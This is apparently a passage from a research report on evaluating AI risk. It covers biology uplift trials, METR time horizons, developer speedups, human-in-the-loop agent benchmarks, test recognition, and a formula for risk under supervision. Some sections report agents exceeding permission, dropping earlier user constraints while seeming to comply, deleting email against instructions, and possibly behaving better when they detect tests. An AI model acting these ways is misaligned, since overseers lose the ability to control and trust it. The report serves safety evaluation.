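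A standard with so many conditions guards well against false alarms, but it is less suited to showing that a model is safe. A model could give people real help without meeting every condition, for instance if it helped them write new plans but not revise old ones. "No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the study didn't find a large and consistent effect.

In the same study, experts judged the model's instruction to be at least equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology plans, nearly double the 10% that Gupta and colleagues had set as a warning level. A test that graded only the model's output would have led to a warning, but the people using the model did not produce materially better plans. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of whether they would work are informed guesses.

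#### Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested a more recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, with biologists instead of novices. For its April 2026 system card, the company asked people with PhD-level training but no background in weapons to write a complete plan for recreating a known virus. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

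The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the ten with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview also wrote five plans alone, working as an agent with extra tools, and averaged 4.0. Unlike the novices in the computer-based study, the biologists with Mythos Preview did about as well as the model alone. They may have been better than the novices at recognising good answers, but five plans from the model are too few to rule out a sizeable difference either way.

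The average number of critical failures is also a poor measure of danger. If any one failure ruins the procedure, a plan with four is no more likely to work than a plan with seven. Plans are improving by this measure, and the best one made with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. But risk could stay near zero for several model generations and then rise quickly once plans with none start to appear.

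Earlier results from the same trials show how noisy averages from such small groups are. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days and the later groups had three, though all had 16 hours of working time.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. A model working alone wouldn't start from that idea, so adding a person can make the result worse.

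### What forecasters expected

Models had already outperformed experts on biology tests by early 2025, so forecasts of the Active Site trial offer a rough check on how well people can predict uplift from test scores. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks.

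| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected AI to help much more than it appeared to. Superforecasters came closest, but even they expected it to double the success rate. The virologists were the least accurate because they greatly overestimated how well novices in both groups would do. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median forecasts imply a relative gain of only a third, which is close to the 1.4 times that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task.

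The trial was too small to prove the superforecasters wrong about a doubling. It more clearly refutes the expectation that a quarter or more of novices with AI would succeed.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median estimate would be 0.7%. Forecasters therefore treat laboratory skill as one obstacle among several, which seems right, since someone who can produce a virus still has to choose, obtain and release a dangerous one.

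They expected only slow progress. Their median forecast for novices with AI was a 7% success rate if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If 11% is right and the internet-only rate stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 650 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A repeat of the original size would probably again find no significant difference.

### Whether novices matter most

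Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that it studied the wrong people. Someone with no laboratory experience faces so many obstacles that removing a few of them makes little difference, whereas a trained person may be stuck on one problem that AI can solve. On this view, trained people gain dangerous abilities first, so a trial of novices would reveal the risk too late.

Past cases partly support this argument. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science. US investigators concluded that a government biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. But Aum's biological attacks failed, so even graduate training was not enough.

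The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if they could, in a country of 300 million people, 200,000 of whom have a biology PhD. That gives about 300 would-be attackers without the degree and an expected 0.2 with it. Trained people would pose the greater risk only if each was more than about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could easily be true while almost no novice can succeed, but not if AI gave novices even a small chance. The importance of novices therefore depends partly on the uplift that the trials are designed to measure.

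There is little evidence on who gains most from using AI in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic repeatedly found that it helped users most in the areas they knew least about, though one expert warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field.

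Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on how well participants grew cells. But they had excluded anyone with real laboratory experience, so they compared only beginners, whose experience differed slightly. In RAND's hacking trial, the measured gain was larger for novices than for technical users, but the difference could be due to chance.

Trials with experts would help, but they are harder to run. Experts are scarcer than undergraduates, and they differ so much from one another that two small groups may be unequal from the start. One solution is to have each expert do one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, and then compare that expert's two results. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, also notes that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure, and wants researchers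 to start testing designs for expert trials now.

### Trials that finish after the models have moved on

The results above are for models that companies have since replaced several times. Participants in the Active Site trial began with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models such as o3. GPT-5 became available on day 28 of the 39-day trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. The computer-based study used models of roughly the same generation, and the Los Alamos pilot used an older one.

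Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Two months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card. In the computer-based study, novices with AI scored 27.7% on that test and experts scored 22.2%. Novices might not get the full benefit of the better model, but they would start from much better answers.

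By September 2026, Anthropic had gone further, judging in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which introduces the current model, warns that people could misuse abilities at this level to create dangerous weapons.

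The Active Site result doesn't contradict that judgement, since it concerns models more than a year older and doesn't rule out a real effect even from those. But the judgement goes beyond what the public laboratory evidence shows. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning, notes that the company now focuses on whether its models can replace or speed up expert researchers, because it already treats several of them as able to help people who have basic training. The reviewers encourage Anthropic to expand its tests with people and to commission independent ones.

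The delay is hard to avoid. In the METR article, the trial's co-author says that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running, and that companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Preparing the trial took four people more than a year. Money was less of a problem, as the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the leading biology benchmarks, though more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test.

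The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months and using its results to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each new model in between. If a trial found more uplift than the benchmarks had suggested, companies could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This would be too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies people already have.

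## Benchmark scores and the speed of developers who use AI

Researchers can best compare how an agent scores on its own with what people get done using it in software development. The comparison matters for safety because autonomous coding tests inform judgements about whether AI could speed up AI research, which would leave companies less time to prepare safeguards for each new model. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's current policy sets a threshold for this acceleration. The company meets it if its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in its share-offering documents that it might meet the threshold imminently.

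People direct and check much of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a model.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known autonomous score for coding is METR's time horizon, which rates an agent by the length of the tasks it can do. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the task, not the time the agent runs.

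METR has each agent attempt a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, six times per task, and scores the results automatically. It then fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then *h* × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour.

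An agent's chance of success on tasks at its horizon is even on average, but it varies widely from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Models have since become too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). In May, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

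*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, presented new evidence on public models in November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

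The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, though the recent pace may be closer to once every four months. The slower rate would take Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 30 hours by November, and the faster rate would take it to about 60. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Both November figures are therefore rough guesses, and they apply only to well-specified tasks like those in the original set.

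### Developers timed with and without AI

METR tested whether AI helped 16 experienced open-source developers with 246 tasks from their own projects, randomly choosing the tasks on which the developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Leading models in early 2025 had horizons of about an hour, so they might have been expected to help developers with tasks of about that length.

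That result is now out of date because the models and tools have changed so much, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' estimates of their own speed.

In August 2025, METR (2026) began a follow-up with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Chance could explain either result, but METR called the data weak evidence mainly for another reason.

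Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept a ban on AI.

Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide most of the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI roughly halves the total time for all ten. If the developer withholds the long task, the measured saving will be only 5%.

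It also became hard to measure how long each task took, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its raw estimates understate the gain.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) re-analyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. But the data include only tasks that developers had been willing to risk doing without AI, so the re-analysis can't measure the speedup on the tasks they held back.

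### Newer estimates

More recent estimates are higher, but they rely on surveys, code counts and company records instead of random assignment. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported a median threefold gain in speed and a gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' estimates had been in the first trial.

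In July, Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce to estimate how much faster they work. They were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If *M* is the increase in code and β is now the share of time that researchers used to spend coding, a simple economic model gives a gain in research output of

U = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.8. If AI code is 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase in code is a factor of 4.4, and output rises by a factor of about 2.1. Kwa draws the 1.83 figure loosely from METR's first trial. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa estimates that output rises by a factor of about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

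METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing staff. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

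Progress also speeds up less than individual researchers do, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers to work perhaps ten times as fast. That is far above Kwa's estimate, which covers an earlier period and only the gains from coding. The size of the gain is therefore very uncertain, but the 2025 slowdown isn't evidence that today's models can't speed up AI research.

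Agents' success on real work is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons derived from benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work. The exact ratio deserves little weight because Naam converted scores from another index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and because some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible. But even a much smaller ratio would mean that benchmark scores greatly overstate how reliably an agent works alone inside a company.

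### When maintainers judge the code

Part of the difference comes from how benchmarks define success. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and an automatic grader runs tests to check whether an agent has fixed each one. For a review published in March 2026, METR asked four maintainers, who decide what code enters a project, to judge 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes AI had written.

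The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the automatic score on average. Some of that gap arose because maintainers disagree about what is good enough, even when a human wrote the code. To allow for this, METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

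After the adjustment, the average gap was 24 points. The two gaps imply that the models scored about 58% on the automatic tests, while maintainers accepted about 23% of their attempts, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human-written changes. The true acceptance rate for such changes could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, still substantial at either end. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke existing code or didn't solve the problem, despite passing the tests.

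The comparison may still underrate the agents, because each had one attempt and no feedback. A human developer can usually revise a change after a maintainer objects, and the accepted human changes may have been revised this way. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. The agents might have fixed some of the rejected changes after one comment about a missing convention.

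### What supervision removes and what it adds

Automatic scoring, missing context and the time people spend on review can each make a benchmark score a less reliable guide to how much work a developer gets done. Supervision reduces the first two effects but adds review time.

#### Automatic scoring

A developer who reads the code can reject work that passed inadequate tests or send it back for revision. Review helps only if it is careful, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment left most of the hidden faults unfixed.

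The 24-point gap shouldn't be subtracted from hacking scores, because automatic scoring is much closer to an attacker's standard than to a maintainer's. An attacker needs only a script that works once, while a maintainer cares whether code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

#### Missing context

METR gives agents self-contained tasks, while real work often depends on earlier conversations or knowledge of a particular program. A supervisor can supply this information, as Claude Code users often do when they interrupt the agent. Benchmarks that run the same tasks with and without a user can measure how much this information helps.

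The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, which also depends on how well they know the code. METR mostly times contractors who are new to the code, so an expert on the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. An agent that matches the contractor may save that expert little time.

But missing context doesn't explain the whole gap. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from projects in the first developer trial. METR checked every task description and judged that the agent had the information it needed. The agent passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use. Common problems included missing tests and poor documentation.

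#### The cost of review

An autonomous evaluation doesn't count the time people spend writing requests, reading results and fixing mistakes. METR estimated that the 15 changes would take an average of 42 minutes to repair, and that those that had passed the tests would take about 26 minutes. The original developers had taken about 78 minutes per task. By this rough estimate, using the agent would save time only if writing the request, waiting and reviewing together took less than 36 minutes. This could help explain why developers were slower with AI in 2025, although they worked with it interactively rather than only repairing finished code.

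Better agents produce work that needs fewer repairs, but someone may still have to read it. If checking takes a fifth of the time a project used to need and AI doesn't speed it up, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Halving the checking time raises that limit to ten times.

A company under pressure to move faster therefore has a reason to review less, which would also make the person a weaker safeguard. Kwa suggests that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any code. An estimate based on today's review habits could then understate how much AI accelerates research, even if the model hasn't improved.

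## Whether agents behave differently when a person can step in

The upper-limit argument and the argument from fading approval both assume that an agent acts the same whether or not a person is there. Measurements of how fast developers work with AI don't test this assumption. Two benchmarks from 2026 test part of it by giving agents the same tasks with and without a person. In both, a language model plays the person.

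### A partner who knows more than the agent

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 397 tasks in coding, research planning, bargaining and customer service. It grades human involvement from A1 to A5. The agent works alone at A1 and asks for input only at key points at A2. The agent and the person are equal partners at A3. The person leads at A4, and the task depends on them throughout at A5. The experiments covered A1, A3 and A4.

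The person can take part in three ways. Clarification supplies missing information before the agent commits to a plan, and feedback corrects an existing plan or draft. Control, which includes approval steps, determines whether an action goes ahead.

In one airline task, the customer wanted the cheapest economy flights on the following day. When the agent worked alone, it kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. When it worked as a partner, it asked which cabin the customer wanted, was told economy, and got approval before changing the booking.

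Working with a partner raised the five models' average success rate by 8.4 percentage points. The largest recovery was in research, where GPT-4.1 solved with a partner 65.4% of the tasks it had failed alone. But a recovery rate doesn't count tasks that the agent solved alone but failed with a partner. Wu and colleagues' percentages for GPT-4.1 imply the following counts.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a partner | Gained | Lost |
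|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 |
| Telecom service | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Retail service | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 |
| Airline service | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |

GPT-4.1 gained 73 tasks with a partner but lost 22 of the 90 it had solved alone. Each task ran only once per setting, so chance could explain some of these changes. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, recovered almost nothing. All five models are old, and current agents may gain more or less from a partner.

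The gains depend heavily on which tasks Wu and colleagues chose. They excluded any task that an agent with the same information, tools and permissions could complete identically without a person. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that people can help an agent that lacks something they have, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

#### When more involvement did harm

GPT-4.1 also attempted the coding and research tasks at A4, where the simulated person volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. Its success rate in coding was 39% alone, 52% with a partner and 63% at A4. In research, the rates were 13%, 67% and 70%.

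These averages include some losses. At A4, agents completed 27 tasks that had failed at A3 but failed 13 that had succeeded. A language model reviewed the 13 and attributed seven to input that came too early and six to input that was redundant or distracting. It attributed none to misleading input, so even correct information can apparently cause an agent to fail.

#### What the safety scores measure

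Wu and colleagues measured safety on 35 tasks that involved actions requiring approval. They counted an agent as safe on a task if it never took such an action without first getting approval. Moving from A1 to A3 raised the share of tasks on which agents were safe by an average of 26.9 percentage points. There is no corresponding figure for A4. For GPT-4.1, they also tested the channels separately.

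| Channels open to the person | Safe tasks |
|---|---|
| Clarification only | 51% |
| Feedback only | 54% |
| Control only | 100% |
| All three | 97% |

Much of this difference follows from how safety is defined. Without the control channel, nobody can approve anything, so an agent counts as safe only if it doesn't take the protected action. When the channel is open, an approved action counts as safe even if approving it was a mistake, so a simulated user who approved every request could still produce a score of 100%.

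The scores show that GPT-4.1 nearly always got permission when it could. How much harm this prevents depends on how often people catch harmful actions when asked for permission, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

### A user who adds no new information

*REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 101 command-line tasks, running each model in three agent programs: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a research agent called Terminus-2. In one mode, the agent received full instructions and worked alone. In the other, a scripted user revealed the same instructions in about 16 pieces, changed some constraints, and granted or refused permission. An automatic check graded the final result the same way in both modes.

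Each script also included six situations that tested how well the agent worked with its user. In one, the user asks the agent to bundle some files, and the agent has to notice that they are sensitive. The table gives averages across the 11 models, calculated from Liu and colleagues' detailed results.

| Agent program | Tasks passed alone | Tasks passed with a scripted user | Steerability (out of 100) | Safety (out of 100) |
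|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 47.9% | 46.8% | 22 | 28 |
| Terminus-2 | 47.1% | 45.4% | 25 | 14 |
| Codex | 45.5% | 48.9% | 26 | 26 |
| All | 46.8% | 47.0% | 25 | 22 |

The overall pass rate in RealCLI was nearly the same with and without a user. This result probably differs from HAS-Bench's because RealCLI's user had no information beyond the full instructions. A person probably helps most when they have information the agent can't get otherwise. In a capture-the-flag exercise with everything in the sandbox, they have little to add except skill.

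The average hides large changes in both directions. Qwen3.8 Max in Codex rose from 45.5% to 61.2%, while Hy3 in Terminus-2 fell from 33.7% to 22.8%. In Claude Code, about 18% of runs went from failure to success when a user was present, and about as many went from success to failure. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs. An agent with an even chance of solving a task would get different results in two identical runs half the time, so researchers would need to compare repeated unsupervised runs to isolate the user's effect.

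#### Steering and safety

Steerability covers whether a user can interrupt and redirect the agent, and whether the agent keeps to earlier constraints. No combination of model and program scored above 40 on it. Safety scores ranged from 0 to 67, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0 in two of the three programs.

Liu and colleagues gave credit for a type of situation only if the agent handled it perfectly in at least 75% of the tasks where it came up. An agent that handled every type perfectly 70% of the time would score 0, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the agent always behaved unsafely. The scores are useful for ranking agents but can't be used as accident rates.

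In the more detailed results, agents in Claude Code followed a series of changed requests in 98.8% of cases, but kept to constraints from earlier in the conversation in only 54.4%. They handled conflicting instructions properly in 29.3% of cases. An agent may therefore follow its user's latest message while dropping a safety limit the user set earlier.

The user might not notice that the agent has broken a constraint, either. Most of these failures showed up in the finished work, and in about half of those where Liu and colleagues also checked the conversation, someone who read only the agent's replies would think it had followed the constraint. Such a failure is harder to notice than that of OpenClaw, which kept deleting email while its user told it to stop.

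RealCLI gives no safety score for agents working alone, so it can't show whether having a user made them safer. But it does weaken the argument that an unsupervised result is an upper limit on risk, because having a user also led agents to take additional actions. In Claude Code, agents with a user typically made 1.4 to 3.6 times as many tool calls as agents working alone, depending on the model. Some of these actions had no counterpart in the unsupervised run, though more calls don't necessarily mean more harm.

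### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users don't get tired, skim a request or click "yes" to get back to work. RealCLI's simulated user, GLM-5.3, was told never to approve a technical choice that the script didn't cover. Real Claude Code users, by contrast, approve more than nine in ten permission prompts. A benchmark with such a disciplined user can measure how an agent responds to careful supervision, but not the effects of approval fatigue.

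Simulations also differ from real conversations in less obvious ways. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when something went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

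HAS-Bench has the same weakness. On a sample of 60 tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 15% of the time alone and between 27% and 40% of the time with a partner, depending on which model played the partner. The agent did better with every partner, but the size of the gain depends on the simulation. Changing only the simulated user's personality, for instance from a detailed reviewer to an impatient one, changed the success rate in coding by up to 22 percentage points.

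#### Evidence from real people

*KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 115 hours of recordings of 50 professionals from 40 occupations doing their own work with AI agents, mainly Claude. Annotators identified 692 pieces of agent output and labelled what happened to each. The professionals used 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. In legal work they modified 41%, about twice the share in any other field.

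The professionals rejected output far more often than Claude Code users refuse permission prompts, but they were judging finished work, which is easier to assess than a command that hasn't run yet. One video producer, for example, dropped a clip because its sound was unusable. The study had no approval prompts and didn't compare the agents with agents working alone, so it can't provide a catch rate or show whether the agents behaved differently.

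A study by Hayati and colleagues gives another reason to distrust simulated users. They showed models a recording that ended when the agent delivered its output, then asked them to predict the person's response. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly predicted that people would use 71% of the outputs they rejected. A model that overestimates acceptance this much may also accept too much when it plays the user, though predicting a response is a different task.

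People also supervise in different ways. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, watched 20 people complete 400 web tasks with an agent and sorted them into four groups: those who rarely stepped in, those who stepped in often, those who made brief corrections and handed control back, and those who took over late and finished the task themselves. An unsupervised test approximates only the first group's conditions, and no single simulated user can represent all four groups.

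A simpler experiment would separate the agent's behaviour from the person's contribution. Evaluators could run the same tasks with no approval step and then with a script that approves every request and adds nothing. If the agent proposed different actions in the second case, the approval step itself would have to be the cause. The script would also be a fairly realistic stand-in for the many users who approve everything.

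### Asking instead of guessing

An agent given a vague instruction can ask what the user meant, but in an autonomous test nobody answers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do in that situation. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code. Some versions named the exact target, while others said only something like "the old one". The agents ran with approval prompts switched off.

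When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and program. Vagueness about the target increased these errors the most. Agents were almost as willing to act when the wording put the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would spread. Ji and colleagues made most of the instructions vague on purpose, so these rates are much higher than ordinary users should expect.

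The agents could stop and ask a question, and Ji and colleagues recorded when they did. But the study had no condition in which a user answered, so it can't show how many of the mistakes a conversation would have prevented.

HAS-Bench provides partial evidence. In tasks where the user held facts the agent couldn't see, GPT-4.1 solved 48% of its earlier failures when it could only ask for clarification, and 44% when it could only get feedback on its work. Correcting a wrong guess was thus almost as useful as answering a question beforehand, at least in tasks that allow a second attempt. Feedback would come too late if the agent had already done something irreversible, such as permanently deleting the wrong database.

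Having a user available isn't enough if the agent doesn't ask. On HAS-Bench's 30 research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 made little use of its partner and solved none, with or without help. In RealCLI, agents in Claude Code noticed that a user had slipped a large extra job into a request only 52% of the time.

An unsupervised test probably overstates the risk of accidents that start with a vague instruction, because in real use the agent would sometimes ask a question instead of guessing. Claude Code already stops to ask more often on complex tasks. The test could also understate risk if a supervised agent proposes riskier actions because it expects a person to check them. HAS-Bench's safety score would not show this, since a risky action counts as safe once the person approves it.

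### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each company's model family, the newest model did best.

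A model may recognise a test more easily when no person takes part. To draw out models' ability to recognise tests, Li and colleagues used several questions, including whether a conversation seemed natural, with an informal tone and follow-ups that reacted to what had happened. An autonomous evaluation often consists of one carefully written instruction with no follow-ups. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Needham and colleagues, which found that models recognised tests of agents better than tests in general.

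A model that can identify a test when asked might not do so while working, or might do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several studies. In one, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This shows that a model can behave differently in tests, but the researchers had deliberately trained it to do so. In another, Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. That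 result is reassuring, though it can't cover models that recognise a test without saying so.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that benchmark results can mislead unless researchers specify which aspect of awareness they measured. A high score for recognising tests is therefore not evidence that a model games them. However, according to the review, one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

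The direction of the error depends on the test. In a test of ability, a model might deliberately do badly and so look less capable than it is. In a test of tendencies, it might behave well because it expects someone to examine the results. Li and colleagues add that it might behave worse if it realises that actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

The most serious problem with using a test result as an upper limit on real-world harm is that agents may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose an agent tries to take a harmful action in 2% of real tasks but only 0.5% of test runs. A supervisor who blocks half of the harmful actions in real tasks would reduce the rate to 1%, which is still twice the limit set by the test.

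Evaluators can reduce this risk by making tests look more like real work. This may partly explain why OpenAI's replays of real coding sessions gave a clearer warning of GPT-5.6 Sol's overreach than a standard evaluation did, since the model probably had fewer clues that it was being tested.

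## Calculating supervised risk from an unsupervised result

If an agent behaves the same way with and without a person, four numbers are enough to estimate how much harm remains under supervision. For a person acting as a safeguard, the calculation is

harm rate = *r* × (1 − *s* × *q* × *c*)

where *r* is the rate of harm in unsupervised runs, *s* is the share of harmful attempts made in sessions with approval steps, *q* is the chance that a harmful action in such a session triggers a prompt, and *c* is the catch rate. Multiplying *s*, *q* and *c* gives the share of all harmful attempts that a person stops.

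### Worked cases

Assume that *r* is 10 harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks, *s* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.8. The value of *s* would be right if the quarter of Claude Code sessions that start without prompts contained a quarter of the harmful attempts. The value of *q* is close to the 81% of overreach that reached a prompt under the rules Yan's participants wrote. With these values, 60% of harmful attempts reach a person.

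| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harmful outcomes per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Like Anthropic's professional testers | 0.136 | 9.2 |
| Like Yan's participants who reviewed every action | 0.597 | 6.4 |
| Perfect | 1 | 4.0 |

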